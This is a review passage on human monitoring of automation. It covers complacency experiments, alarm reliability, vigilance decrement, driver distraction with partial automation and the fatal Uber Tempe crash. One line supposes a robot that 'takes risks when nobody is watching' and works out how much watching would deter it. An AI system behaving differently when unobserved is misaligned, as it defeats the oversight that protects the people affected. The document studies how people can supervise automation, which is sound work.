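Many of these experiments use the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a computer program that Comstock and Arnegard described in a 1992 NASA report. Participants use a joystick to keep a drifting cursor in the middle of a target, pump fuel from supply tanks into two main tanks that are slowly emptying, and watch four engine gauges. Each gauge has a pointer that wobbles around the middle of its scale. When there is a malfunction, the pointer jumps up or down and wobbles around the new position.

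In the automated version, software monitors the gauges and resets any that go wrong. Sometimes it fails to reset one, and the participant then has ten seconds to notice and press a key. Otherwise, the gauge resets itself and the program records a miss without notifying the participant.

Participants need to watch the cursor most closely, because it drifts away as soon as they stop steering. They can leave the fuel unattended a little longer. Someone who concentrates on the cursor will steer well but may miss an engine fault.

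### Constant and alternating reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people, run in four 30-minute sessions. The automation's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the rest. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability were catching far fewer of the automation's failures than people with alternating reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that constant reliability had made people complacent.

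When the gauges were the only task, people caught failures very efficiently at every level of the automation's reliability. The faults were easy to see, so the misses came from having to steer and manage fuel at the same time. But the experiment could not show whether people looked at the gauges less or looked as often and took in less. The researchers watched people's eyes informally on video and saw no systematic difference between the groups. They suggested that trust rose and fell with the automation's successes and failures, but reported no measurements of trust.

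In *Considering Subjective Trust and Monitoring Behavior in Assessing Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Bagheri and Jamieson of the University of Toronto repeated the experiment in 2004 with an eye tracker and trust ratings. They divided 24 people into four groups of six. Every ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. At high reliability (87.5 per cent), the automation corrected 14 and left two for the participant. At low reliability (56.25 per cent), it left seven.

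| Reliability | Failures left to each participant over two hours (2004) | Detection in 1993 | Detection in 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, high | 24 | Poor | Poorest of all groups |
| Constant, low | 84 | Not significantly different from constant, high | About as good as alternating |
| Alternating | 54 | Much better | Much better than constant, high |

The 1993 and 2004 studies both found that people monitored automation poorly when its reliability was constant and high, but only the 1993 study found the same when reliability was constant and low. That second result was the best evidence that constant reliability itself impairs monitoring. Without it, the 2004 data fit a simpler explanation, that people catch a smaller share of failures when they have encountered fewer of them.

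Even in blocks with only two failures, the alternating groups caught significantly more failures than the constant, high-reliability group, so the number of failures in the current block can't fully explain the difference. But most of those blocks came straight after one with seven failures, which gave participants a good reason to keep looking at the gauges.

Bagheri and Jamieson suspect that their procedure differed from the original, because some details of the 1993 study were hard to obtain. With six people in each group, chance could also explain the disagreement. The group with constant low reliability did worse than the alternating groups in 11 of the 12 comparisons at low reliability, although the overall difference was not significant. A larger experiment might still find that constant reliability does some harm.

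Eye tracking showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation left the longest gaps between looks at the gauges, a difference that informal video observation had not shown. Longer gaps were associated with poorer detection (r = −0.57). This correlation counts each person several times and covers only 189 of the 288 blocks, so it is less certain than it seems. But it is plausible, because a person can't catch a fault that appears and disappears between two looks.

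People who trusted the automation more went longer between looks at it (r = 0.34) and caught fewer failures (r = −0.39). The link between trust and looking is about as strong as in the earlier studies that Patton averaged. Average trust did not differ significantly between the groups, but Bagheri and Jamieson put the power of that test at only 0.3, so it would probably miss a real difference. People with constant, highly reliable automation had the least confidence in their own monitoring, though the difference was just short of significance (p = 0.06). They knew the automation sometimes failed and may have suspected that they were missing failures.

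### Alarms that miss some faults

Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, counted all the malfunctions that either the person or the automation detected. Counting only the failures that people catch can make good automation look bad. The researchers gave the three tasks to 65 students in Berlin, in five groups of 13. One group watched the gauges without help. The other four had a red warning light that came on when it detected a malfunction, but the student still had to find the faulty gauge and reset it. The light gave no false alarms, but it missed between 1 and 5 of the 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute block. The researchers told students that the light was imperfect, but not how imperfect.

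The table gives the results for all three blocks. The last two columns are calculated from the published percentages, the final one on the assumption that students responded to every alarm.

| Reliability of the alarm | Malfunctions detected | Malfunctions undetected, out of 624 | Share of the alarm's misses that students caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 73.2% | 167 | – |
| 68.75% | 90.7% | 58 | 70% |
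| 75% | 92.5% | 47 | 70% |
| 87.5% | 93.3% | 42 | 46% |
| 93.75% | 95.8% | 26 | 33% |

Students with the best alarm apparently caught the smallest share of the malfunctions the alarm missed, but their group had the fewest undetected malfunctions overall. This result might therefore concern someone studying human monitoring, even though an airline would consider it an improvement.

The differences between the four alarm groups were small enough to be due to chance. The last column is particularly uncertain for the best alarm, which missed only 39 malfunctions across the whole group. If the students failed to respond to just one alarm in 50, they would have caught 63 per cent of those misses instead of 33. For the worst alarm, the figure would rise only from 70 to 75 per cent.

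The eye-tracking data are clearer evidence that people adapt. Students with the two best alarms spent relatively little time looking at the gauges, and this hardly changed over the half hour. Students with the worst alarm looked at the gauges more and more, until they did so about as much as students with no alarm. Much of that extra time came from looking less at the cursor. Their steering error rose by 8 per cent between the first and last blocks, while every other group's error fell.

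This extra looking happened only while the warning light was off. Onnasch and colleagues interpret it using Joachim Meyer's distinction between compliance, which is acting when an alarm goes off, and reliance, which is carrying on with other work when it is silent. An alarm that misses faults should reduce reliance, while one that gives many false alarms should mainly reduce compliance.

Students with the best alarms looked at the gauges less, but not because they overestimated the alarms. When asked how reliable their alarms were, they gave average estimates of 80 and 87 per cent, below the true figures of 87.5 and 93.75.

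Onnasch and colleagues set the lowest reliability level to test a result from Wickens and Dixon's 2007 analysis of 22 studies. Wickens and Dixon found that people using automation performed worse than people working alone when its reliability fell below about 70 per cent. Onnasch and colleagues think their gaze data further support this cut-off, because the least reliable alarm did not reduce students' visual checking.

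Students with the worst alarm detected 91 per cent of malfunctions, compared with 73 per cent for students without one. By the last block, the two groups also steered almost equally well. The alarm helped students catch more malfunctions with the same amount of looking, but it did not free any attention for other work. A supervisor who mainly wants to avoid missed faults would be better off with the alarm.

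The drawbacks may be greater in other tasks. Onnasch and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment by Wickens and colleagues in which people controlled simulated unmanned aircraft with help from an alarm that was only 60 per cent reliable. People whose alarm tended to miss events looked at the task it was meant to support more than people with no alarm did, but still performed worse on it. The Berlin sessions also lasted only 30 minutes, and students might not be able to keep up so much extra looking for a whole shift.

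### Automation that almost never fails

The automation in a modern aircraft is far more reliable than any of these alarms. In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) ran two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. According to Onnasch and colleagues, reliability was 87, 98 or 99.7 per cent, and participants completed three sessions of about 100 minutes each. Bailey and Scerbo also tested whether people could detect a single automation failure.

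As the automation became more reliable, people trusted it more and monitored it less well. They also did worse when the displays required more thought. This fits the sampling models, in which a hard-to-read display makes each look longer or less likely to reveal a fault.

Bailey and Scerbo report that monitoring got worse as people gained experience with the system, but Onnasch and colleagues summarise the same work as showing no effect of time on the task. On either account, people did not get better at monitoring the automation after several hours with it.

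Some of this decline may be sensible. Automation that is 99.7 per cent reliable fails about 43 times less often than automation that is 87 per cent reliable, so under the square-root rule a supervisor should look at it six to seven times less often. Each person's result also depends largely on luck when there is only one failure to catch.

### The dispute over complacency

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency as a shift of attention from the automated task to competing manual tasks. They find it in experts as well as beginners, and conclude that simple practice does not overcome it. They propose that it depends on the person, the situation and the automation together.

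It is hard to measure how much monitoring depends on the individual. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, gave 475 people an online questionnaire about their attitudes to automation. Those with more favourable attitudes to monitoring reported less complacency in hypothetical situations (r = −0.42). Attitudes to using automation to reduce workload were not significantly related to reported complacency. But people's reports of their own looking can be inaccurate, as Senders found with pilots, and hypothetical situations do not recreate the pressure of doing three tasks at once.

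Moray and Inagaki had raised a more basic objection in 2000, which Bagheri and Jamieson take up. A missed failure shows complacency only if the person looked less often than the best strategy requires. Someone who checks the gauges at random moments, on average every ten seconds, will by chance miss about 37 per cent of faults that last ten seconds, because some gaps between looks are longer than others.

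This objection weakens the argument from experts and practice. An expert with a good sampling strategy will still miss failures that occur between looks, and further practice may only make the strategy more habitual. The simulation also gives no feedback about missed failures, so people have little chance to learn from their mistakes. Practice with feedback might still help, even though practice in the simulation did not.

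The result with the gauges as the only task does not settle the dispute either. People with nothing else to do lose nothing by watching the gauges all the time, so a rational supervisor and one prone to complacency would both catch most failures. Both would miss more if each glance at the gauges took time from other work.

#### Why the best strategy ignored reliability

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson looked for the best strategy for the simulation by assigning penalties to different ways of dividing attention and calculating which had the lowest penalty. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. This is surprising, because under the square-root rule a supervisor should look less often when failures are rarer.

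The ten-second deadline is a likely explanation. Under the square-root rule, harm builds up over time, but in the simulation a participant who notices a fault after one second does no better than one who notices it after nine, as long as there is still time to press the key.

Suppose a participant looks at the gauges every T seconds, where T is at least 10, and always recognises a fault. The chance of looking during a ten-second fault is 10/T. Let f be the number of automation failures per second, v the loss from missing one, and c the cost of a look. On average, looking brings a net gain per second of

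(10fv − c)/T.

If 10fv is greater than c, the gain is largest when T is as small as possible, so the participant should look every ten seconds. Looking more often would not catch any more faults. If 10fv is less than c, every look loses more than it gains, so the participant should never look. Reliability affects f, so it determines whether looking is worthwhile, but it doesn't affect the best interval between looks.

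This table shows how expensive a miss must be to justify looking every ten seconds, if there are 16 malfunctions in ten minutes.

| Reliability | Automation failures per ten minutes | Looking pays if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 56.25% | 7 | 9 looks |
| 87.5% | 2 | 30 looks |
| 99.7% | 0.048 | 1,250 looks |

The best strategy is therefore the same at both of the Toronto reliability levels if a miss is worse than 30 looks. If a miss is only as bad as 20 looks, the best strategy is to look at the unreliable automation every ten seconds and ignore the reliable automation. Senders's work suggests that checking a gauge takes 0.4 seconds, so checking all four takes 1.6 seconds, and doing this every ten seconds would require a monitoring share of 16 per cent.

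A standard based on Senders's theory would also be the same for every group, because it depends on how fast the pointers move, and all the groups had the same number of malfunctions. The automation changed only how many malfunctions the participant had to correct.

#### What the gaze data establish

Bagheri and Jamieson then applied their model to data from their earlier experiment. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the other groups, but they became more efficient over time. The time between their looks grew during the first three blocks, then shrank towards that of the other groups. Bagheri and Jamieson argue that this is inconsistent with complacency, because complacent people should have looked less and less often.

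Their data are evidence against a slow decline into inattention, but not against complacency in the sense Moray and Inagaki proposed. If the best strategy was the same for everyone, the group with the longest gaps between looks probably looked too rarely, at least in the first half hour. That would be complacency even if they later corrected it.

The evidence for the correction is also weak. The group had only six people, and the groups did not differ significantly in how their gaps between looks changed over time, so the shrinking gaps could be due to chance.

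Another problem is that the Toronto and Berlin researchers told people the three tasks were equally important without specifying how much steering error was worth accepting to catch one more engine fault. Participants had to decide this for themselves, and someone who cared more about the cursor could reasonably look at the gauges less. An experiment could avoid this ambiguity by paying people a stated amount for each task, as Farmer and colleagues did with typing and tracking.

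Parasuraman and Manzey have good evidence that reliable automation and competing work draw attention away from monitoring, and that people miss failures as a result. Moray and Inagaki are right that shifting attention to other work may still be a good use of it. The Toronto group with constant, highly reliable automation probably watched it too little, but only if a missed engine fault was serious enough to justify regular checks.

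### Checking a computer's diagnosis

Other experiments avoid part of this difficulty by using a task where the researcher knows exactly what a full check involves. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) simulated the life-support system of a space capsule. When something breaks, software suggests a diagnosis. Participants can usually verify it by opening two to four particular readings, each of which stays visible for ten seconds after a mouse click. Meanwhile, they must record the carbon dioxide level every minute.

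The readings stay hidden until someone clicks on them, so the researchers know which ones each participant opened. In earlier studies with this simulation, between 21 and 75 per cent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not opened all the readings they needed. Only a minority of the participants who had opened all of those readings accepted the wrong diagnosis.

Skipping some readings may be reasonable if the software is almost always right, so the measure shows that people reduced their attention but not whether they reduced it too much.

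In the first of their two experiments, Manzey and colleagues compared groups using three versions of the software with a group that had no help. One version only diagnosed the fault, another also recommended what to do, and the third carried out the repair once the participant agreed. All three improved performance and reduced workload. Complacency appeared with every version and did not depend on how much of the job the software did.

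This differs from an earlier study by Sarter and Schroeder, which Manzey and colleagues describe. Pilots flew in simulated icing conditions with software that either only identified where the ice was or also recommended a response. Compared with flying without help, they made more correct decisions when the software's information was accurate and did worse when it was inaccurate, especially if the software recommended a response. Despite their skill, they followed its advice even though the aircraft's motion contradicted it, and they did not need to look away from their work to notice the contradiction.

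In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found three ways people came to accept a wrong diagnosis. Some did not open all the necessary readings. Others saw that the readings contradicted the software but trusted it anyway. Still others opened the right readings but apparently failed to take in what they showed, which the researchers call "looking-but-not-seeing".

Sampling models can account for the errors of people who did not open enough readings. But the other two groups would be classed as having monitored properly under these models, because they looked at everything they needed to. To find those groups' errors, researchers have to compare what people looked at with what they decided.

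People's experience with the software also influenced how they used it, and seeing it fail had a stronger effect than seeing it succeed. In the earlier studies, participants were more likely to accept diagnoses without enough checking if they had never seen the software fail in training. The Toronto results were similar, in that people who regularly went through blocks with many failures kept catching failures when they became rarer.

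## Experiments on attention during one long watch

In the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, some people opened the right readings but failed to take them in. Vigilance experiments study this kind of failure by removing most or all other work, so participants have little to do but watch. Even then, people usually catch fewer rare signals as the watch goes on.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, trained British observers on long flights over the Bay of Biscay were missing German submarines on their radar screens. Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review by Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025). He built a test in which a six-inch pointer moved around a blank white face, one step a second. Occasionally the pointer skipped a step, and the participant had to report the skip.

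Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, reports a schedule of 12 skips in 20 minutes. Millisecond's *Mackworth Clock Vigilance Test*, a computer version modelled on the original, has 12 in 30 minutes. Both could be right if each half-hour ended with ten minutes without skips. Either way, at most about one movement in a hundred was a skip.

Detection fell by about 10 per cent after the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two hours, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council. Shalev calls the early fall drastic. How large it seems depends partly on whether one counts hits or misses. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) reproduce three early curves from different laboratories, all with about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection fell from about 85 to 75 per cent, so misses rose by two-thirds.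 In the other two, it fell from around 70 per cent to just over 50.

Mackworth also varied the conditions. People who took a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes recovered fully. Others watched the clock while waiting for a telephone call, and did worse overall until the call came after an hour. The caller urged them to try harder, and their detection then rose sharply. Adding a display of an aircraft supposedly entering a danger zone, where participants should expect more signals, had no effect.

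Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 later studies of simple visual signals. When the signal stayed still, the loss in detection was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. The loss was larger for moving signals, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. Teichner considered the data poor because few researchers had measured how visible the signal was before the watch began, and participants had very little practice. Many researchers also averaged their results over 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the steepest part of the decline.

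More complicated displays do not necessarily worsen the decline in detection. The National Research Council chapter describes experiments by Adams and colleagues in which people monitored 6 to 36 sources for several hours. Their detection declined little or not at all, though they missed many signals throughout. But when Jerison gave people three displays, detection began to fall from the first signal.

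### Missing a signal or declining to report it

Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that a falling detection rate can have more than one cause. Signal detection theory separates two of them. Suppose a student watches a robot load trays and must report the unstable ones. Each tray gives the student an impression of instability, whose strength varies by chance. Unstable trays give a stronger impression on average, but some stable trays seem less stable than some unstable ones. The student reports any tray whose impression exceeds some cut-off.

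Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how far the cut-off lies above the midpoint between them, so a higher c means greater reluctance to report. Both follow from the hit rate H (the share of unstable trays reported) and the false-alarm rate F (the share of stable trays reported):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z is 0 for 50 per cent and 1 for 84 per cent. The table uses invented numbers to show three ways the hit rate can fall by the same amount.

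| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84% | 7% | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Later, if the student is more reluctant | 69% | 2% | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Later, if the student is less sensitive | 69% | 16% | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Later, if the student takes in nothing from 18% of trays | 69% | 5% | 2.1 | 0.55 |

The reluctant student still notices that something is odd and might respond to a higher reward for reporting it. The less sensitive student needs a clearer view or a rest. The last row is a problem for the theory because a student whose only problem is occasional lapses of attention appears both less sensitive and more reluctant.

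Rare false alarms cause another problem, because they can make sensitivity appear to fall when only the observer's criterion has changed. If d′ stays at 4 while c rises from 0.5 to 1, hits fall from 93 to 84 per cent and false alarms from 0.6 to 0.1 per cent. In a block with 75 non-signals, the observer will usually make no false alarms in either case. Since z(0) is infinite, researchers have to replace the zero with a small positive rate. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) uses 1 per cent. The calculated d′ then falls from 3.8 to 3.3.

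### Which tasks reduce sensitivity

The first studies to apply the theory disagreed. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory found that people became more reluctant to report signals over time but no less sensitive to them, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that people watching for brief pauses in a moving clock hand became less sensitive. In a 1977 review of the field, John Swets concluded that studies consistently found growing reluctance, and that when sensitivity fell significantly, it fell by about 20 per cent.

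Raja Parasuraman proposed that sensitivity (d′) falls only when events come quickly and the observer must compare each one with a remembered standard. In an experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, he played sounds 15 or 30 times a minute. Some participants listened for a tone within a burst of noise, and others for a tone slightly louder than usual, which requires remembering how loud the usual one was. Hits and false alarms fell in every group, but d′ fell only for the louder-tone task at the fast rate.

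The largest pooled estimate came from See and colleagues in 1995. Across 138 conditions from 42 studies, sensitivity fell by an average of 0.73 on their scale, with a median of 0.55. These figures are probably larger than the usual standardised measure would give, because they divided each change by a figure that leaves out stable differences between people. They concluded that sensitivity losses were much more common than Parasuraman had thought. Losses still depended on the task, and the largest predicted effect, about 1.0, was for tasks in which people compared rapidly presented sensory stimuli with a remembered standard.

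Thomson and colleagues challenged this conclusion in 2016. They asked people to respond to words for four-legged creatures. For one group, they included words for other creatures as decoys to provoke more false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to fall when they counted every response. When they compared only the targets with the decoys, sensitivity held steady and people became more reluctant to respond. Klein and Feltmate reply that Thomson and colleagues ignored large parts of the older literature, but they accept that false alarms near zero can make sensitivity seem to fall.

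Newer methods have not settled what changes during a long watch. McCarley and Yamani varied the strength of the signals and found lower sensitivity, greater reluctance to report a signal, and more lapses, in which people miss a signal however strong it is. Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the method to a larger dataset and found evidence for lapses rather than lower sensitivity. Two recent conference abstracts also differ. *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* reports that 56 people became both less sensitive and more reluctant, while *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports a change in reluctance only. Growing reluctance is the best supported of the three changes. Sensitivity probably falls in some fast tasks that rely on memory, but many published estimates of the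 loss are likely to be too high.

Some of the reluctance may be sensible. Participants usually practise with far more signals than they will meet in the experiment, so they start out expecting too many. Craig reanalysed 30 studies and found that people tended to report more signals than there were at first, and then brought their reports into line with the true rate. A supervisor who has just seen a demonstration full of robot failures might likewise begin a normal day by reporting too many failures, and then adjust.

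### Three explanations

Learning the signal rate does not explain lapses or a loss of sensitivity. Resource theorists argue that performance declines because watching uses up a limited supply of attention, which only rest restores. They point out that the decline is faster in harder tasks and that people report feeling tired and stressed afterwards.

A second explanation is that monotonous work lets attention drift to one's own thoughts. *Mind-wandering increases in frequency over time during task performance* (2025) reports this increase after pooling individual participants' data from many studies. *Mind wandering is associated with worsening attentional vigilance* (2024) links mind-wandering to worse performance later in a task. Neither result rules out depletion, since a tired person may also find it harder to keep their mind on the task. Klein and Feltmate also reproduce data on jumping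 spiders, whose detection rate fell from about 57 to 40 per cent over about 12 minutes, a decline that daydreaming is unlikely to explain.

Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed the third, the opportunity-cost account. A person can apply attention and working memory to only a few things at a time, but using them does not wear them out. Using them on one task means giving up the value of whatever else the person could do with them. When an alternative becomes worth more than the current task, effort starts to feel unpleasant, and the person moves some attention to the alternative, which may be as minor as planning the weekend.

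On this account, the vigilance decrement occurs partly because people decide to divide their attention differently. A student may still be facing the robot after shifting most of their attention to the ungraded papers.

An experimenter can separate depletion from opportunity cost by making watching more valuable late in a session without giving people a rest. Performance should recover if people have only moved their attention elsewhere, but stay low if a resource has run out. The experimenter could also keep the task and rewards the same and put a more attractive alternative within reach. The opportunity-cost account predicts a steeper decline in this case, while depletion gives no reason to expect a steeper decline as long as people don't use the alternative.

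### Rewards, feedback and breaks

*Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (Esterman, Grosso and colleagues, 2016) reports a version of the first test. Thirty-six participants watched photographs that changed gradually from one to the next every 0.8 seconds, and pressed a key for each city but not for the occasional mountain. They began each task with $18. In one task, they lost 25 cents each time they pressed for a mountain. In the other, they would lose the whole $18 if they pressed for one mountain marked with a green border. They believed it could appear at any time, but it always appeared after ten minutes.

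Among people who did the task with small losses first, d′ fell by 0.08 a minute. The threat of one large loss reduced the decline, mainly among people who faced it second. In an earlier study by the same laboratory, several kinds of reward raised overall performance, but it declined as steeply as it did without reward.

Esterman and colleagues reason that the small losses motivate people less as time passes, because less of the $18 remains at stake, whereas the large loss stays constant. But a mistake costs 25 cents in the last minute, as it does in the first, so someone weighing effort against money has no obvious reason to ease off. The large loss may also give participants more reason to pay attention as time passes. If they expect the marked mountain at a random point in a 12-minute task and it has not yet appeared, the chance that it will come in the next minute rises from one in 12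 at the start to one in three after nine minutes. This added incentive might offset some real depletion.

Stronger evidence against depletion comes from an experiment by Hopstaken and colleagues, which Esterman and colleagues describe. After participants' performance had declined over two hours, the researchers offered them an incentive. Their performance recovered without a rest, and so did the widening of their pupils in response to the task, which is a sign of arousal.

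Robison and colleagues used feedback instead of money. In a nine-minute task, 595 students pressed the space bar whenever a zero flashed among Ds and backward Ds, at about one character a second. During a ten-second pause after each of the five blocks, about half the students learned their accuracy for that block, while the others saw only a countdown. The published coefficients imply that the hit rate fell by about 13 percentage points from the first block to the last without feedback, and by about 2 points with it.

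Both groups had the same rest, so depletion alone can't easily explain the difference. But the students with feedback also improved between the first and second blocks, which accounts for some of their steadiness. Nearly all of the measured fall in d′ came from fewer hits, while false alarms hardly changed, and growing reluctance could produce the same pattern. Nine minutes is also too short to show whether a resource would run out in two hours.

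Feedback doesn't always improve vigilance. Robison and colleagues list four published studies in which it made no difference. They also cite experiments in which false feedback helped, so part of the benefit may come from having a score to care about rather than from accurate information.

Breaks work in some experiments and not in others. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1958 study by Jenkins in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. In *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, by contrast, just over 30 people had a break after half an hour, and their sensitivity in the next ten minutes was still below its starting level. Recovery after a break is poor evidence for any one explanation of the decline, because a break both rests people and lets them do something they would rather do.

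### What a late minute of watching is worth

If detection falls during a watch, two supervisors who spend the same share of their time monitoring can give different amounts of protection. Suppose a student spends half of a four-hour shift watching the robot and the other half grading. The student could watch for two hours and then grade for two, or alternate every half hour.

The detection rates below are invented, but they follow the pattern of Mackworth's results. The example assumes that failures are equally likely at any moment, that the student can catch them only as they happen, and that half an hour of grading fully restores attention.

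| | One two-hour watch | Four half-hour watches |
|---|---|---|
| Detection in the first half-hour of watching | 85% | 85% |
| Second | 75% | 85% |
| Third | 73% | 85% |
| Fourth | 71% | 85% |
| Average while watching | 76% | 85% |
| Share of all the shift's failures caught | 38% | 42.5% |

Two hours of short watches, with grading in between, catch more failures than a single two-hour watch. It would take 107 minutes of short watches to protect the parcels as well as 120 minutes of one long watch. This saves only 13 minutes, and the student has to return to the robot three extra times, so the long watch is better if working out what the robot is doing takes more than about four minutes each time. If grading restores only half of the lost attention, the short watches catch about 40 per cent of failures.

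A fall of this size seldom changes whether watching is worthwhile. In the earlier example of coffee and parcels, watching a delivery cost $1 in grading pay and a missed failure cost $10. For a shared tray with a one-in-five chance of going wrong, watching saves $1.70 on average when the student catches 85 per cent of failures and $1.42 at 71 per cent. Both are more than $1, so watching is worthwhile throughout the shift. The decision changes only in borderline cases, such as a delivery with a 12 per cent chance of going wrong, where watching saves an average of $1.02 early in the shift and 85 cents late in it.

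For the robot that takes risks when nobody is watching, the same fall in detection raises the required time from about 23 to about 28 minutes an hour, if the robot allows for missed observations.

The least certain assumption is that grading counts as a break, since reading exam papers also takes sustained attention. If watching depletes a resource that grading also uses, the student may return to the robot no fresher than before. If attention drifts because grading is worth more to the student than watching the robot, half an hour of grading might make the robot easier to watch, or the remaining papers might still be a distraction. Comparing half an hour of rest with half an hour of paid grading between watches would show how much of the benefit of short watches remains when the supervisor has other work to do.

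## What drivers and users of AI agents do outside the laboratory

A partly automated car keeps to its lane and adjusts its speed to traffic, but the driver must be ready to take over at any moment. Unlike participants in a vigilance experiment, drivers of these cars have phones, passengers and food within reach, and decide for themselves when to stop watching the road.

### A month in a car that steers itself

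The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, has worked with the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study drivers who use partial automation. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two of their studies. In one, 29 volunteers each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The researchers compared how often, with and without Volvo's Pilot Assist system, people ate, groomed themselves, used electronics or did other things that occupy the eyes and hands.

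Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) split the drivers into three groups because Volvo updated the software during the study. Their paper, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, gives the size of each group and compares the first two weeks with the last two.

| Group | Drivers | Software | Distraction while using Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
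| A | 10 | Original | Higher in the last two weeks |
| B | 10 | Improved lane-keeping | Higher in the last two weeks |
| C | 9 | Improved lane-keeping and attention reminders | High throughout, at over 30% of the time |

All three groups were more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. The rise in groups A and B looks like a response to experience, but group C doesn't fit. The researchers recruited group C from people who drove a lot on highways, where the system works best. Reagan and colleagues suggest that these drivers came to rely on it sooner. That is possible, because comparing two-week periods can't show a change that happens in the first few days. But group C also had different software, and it had only nine people, so a few habitually distracted drivers could have caused the difference.

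Drivers also choose when to switch the system on. If they do so mainly on quiet, straight roads, where they might have picked up a phone anyway, the comparison with ordinary driving exaggerates the effect of the automation. Recording only what people do with their eyes and hands also misses conversation and daydreaming, so a driver absorbed in an argument with a passenger would be counted as attentive.

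Some drivers seem to limit the risks they take. An earlier study, described in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, included drivers of a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control, which manages speed but not steering. As these drivers got used to the system, they looked at or picked up their phones more often but did not text more often.

### Learning to answer the reminder

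The other 2024 study followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. If Tesla's Autopilot did not detect hands on the steering wheel, it displayed a reminder, which the driver could dismiss by nudging the wheel. If the driver did nothing, the warnings escalated until the car slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

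In just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. Roughly half came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor to detect, so the number of warnings is a poor measure of lapses in attention. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout. One driver was responsible for 12 of the lockouts.

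Between the first week and the fourth, escalations per 1,000 miles fell by 64 per cent, but initial reminders rose by 26 per cent. Around the time of a reminder, drivers also spent more time looking away from the road, doing other things and keeping both hands off the wheel. They had learned how long they could ignore the car and how little they had to do to prevent an escalation. A manufacturer that had only the escalation figure might wrongly conclude that drivers had become more attentive.

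Because the reminders were predictable, they gave drivers little reason to watch the road in between, and the system counted a nudge of the wheel as proof of attention. The study measured attention only during the reminders and the ten seconds before and after each one, so it does not show how much the drivers watched the road overall.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives enough detail to reconstruct the last few seconds before the crash.

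| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The automation detects the woman but does not recognise her as a pedestrian |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve, and an attentive driver could see her |
| 1.2 | The automation registers an imminent collision but holds back from braking |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer away |

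Investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. The operator told them she had been using the car's tablet and that her own phone was in her purse. The tablet had recorded no interaction at the time, and a television show had been streaming on her account throughout the trip.

A camera in the car showed her looking down towards the phone for nearly a third of the trip, so she may have watched the road for as much as two-thirds of it. That is twice the monitoring share that would keep the delivery robot on its safe plan. It was not enough in Tempe because she looked away for too long at a time. Her final look down lasted five seconds, and an earlier one lasted 26.5 seconds. If she had looked away for the same total time but only a second at a time, she would have had a much better chance of seeing the woman.

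The Board blamed the crash mainly on the operator's distraction, which it called a typical effect of automation complacency. Moray and Inagaki objected to inferring complacency from a missed failure alone. In this case, investigators had separate evidence of where the operator was looking, and Uber banned phone use at the wheel, so she was clearly watching less than the stated standard required.

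It is harder to establish why the Uber operator was watching television. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and those trips may have taught her that she could safely look away. She may also have watched television from her first week. Comparing recordings of her earlier trips might have helped distinguish these explanations, but investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed them. One crash also can't show how often other operators did the same. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rule, but managers rarely checked recordings unless someone had reported a possible violation, so the true number could be much higher.

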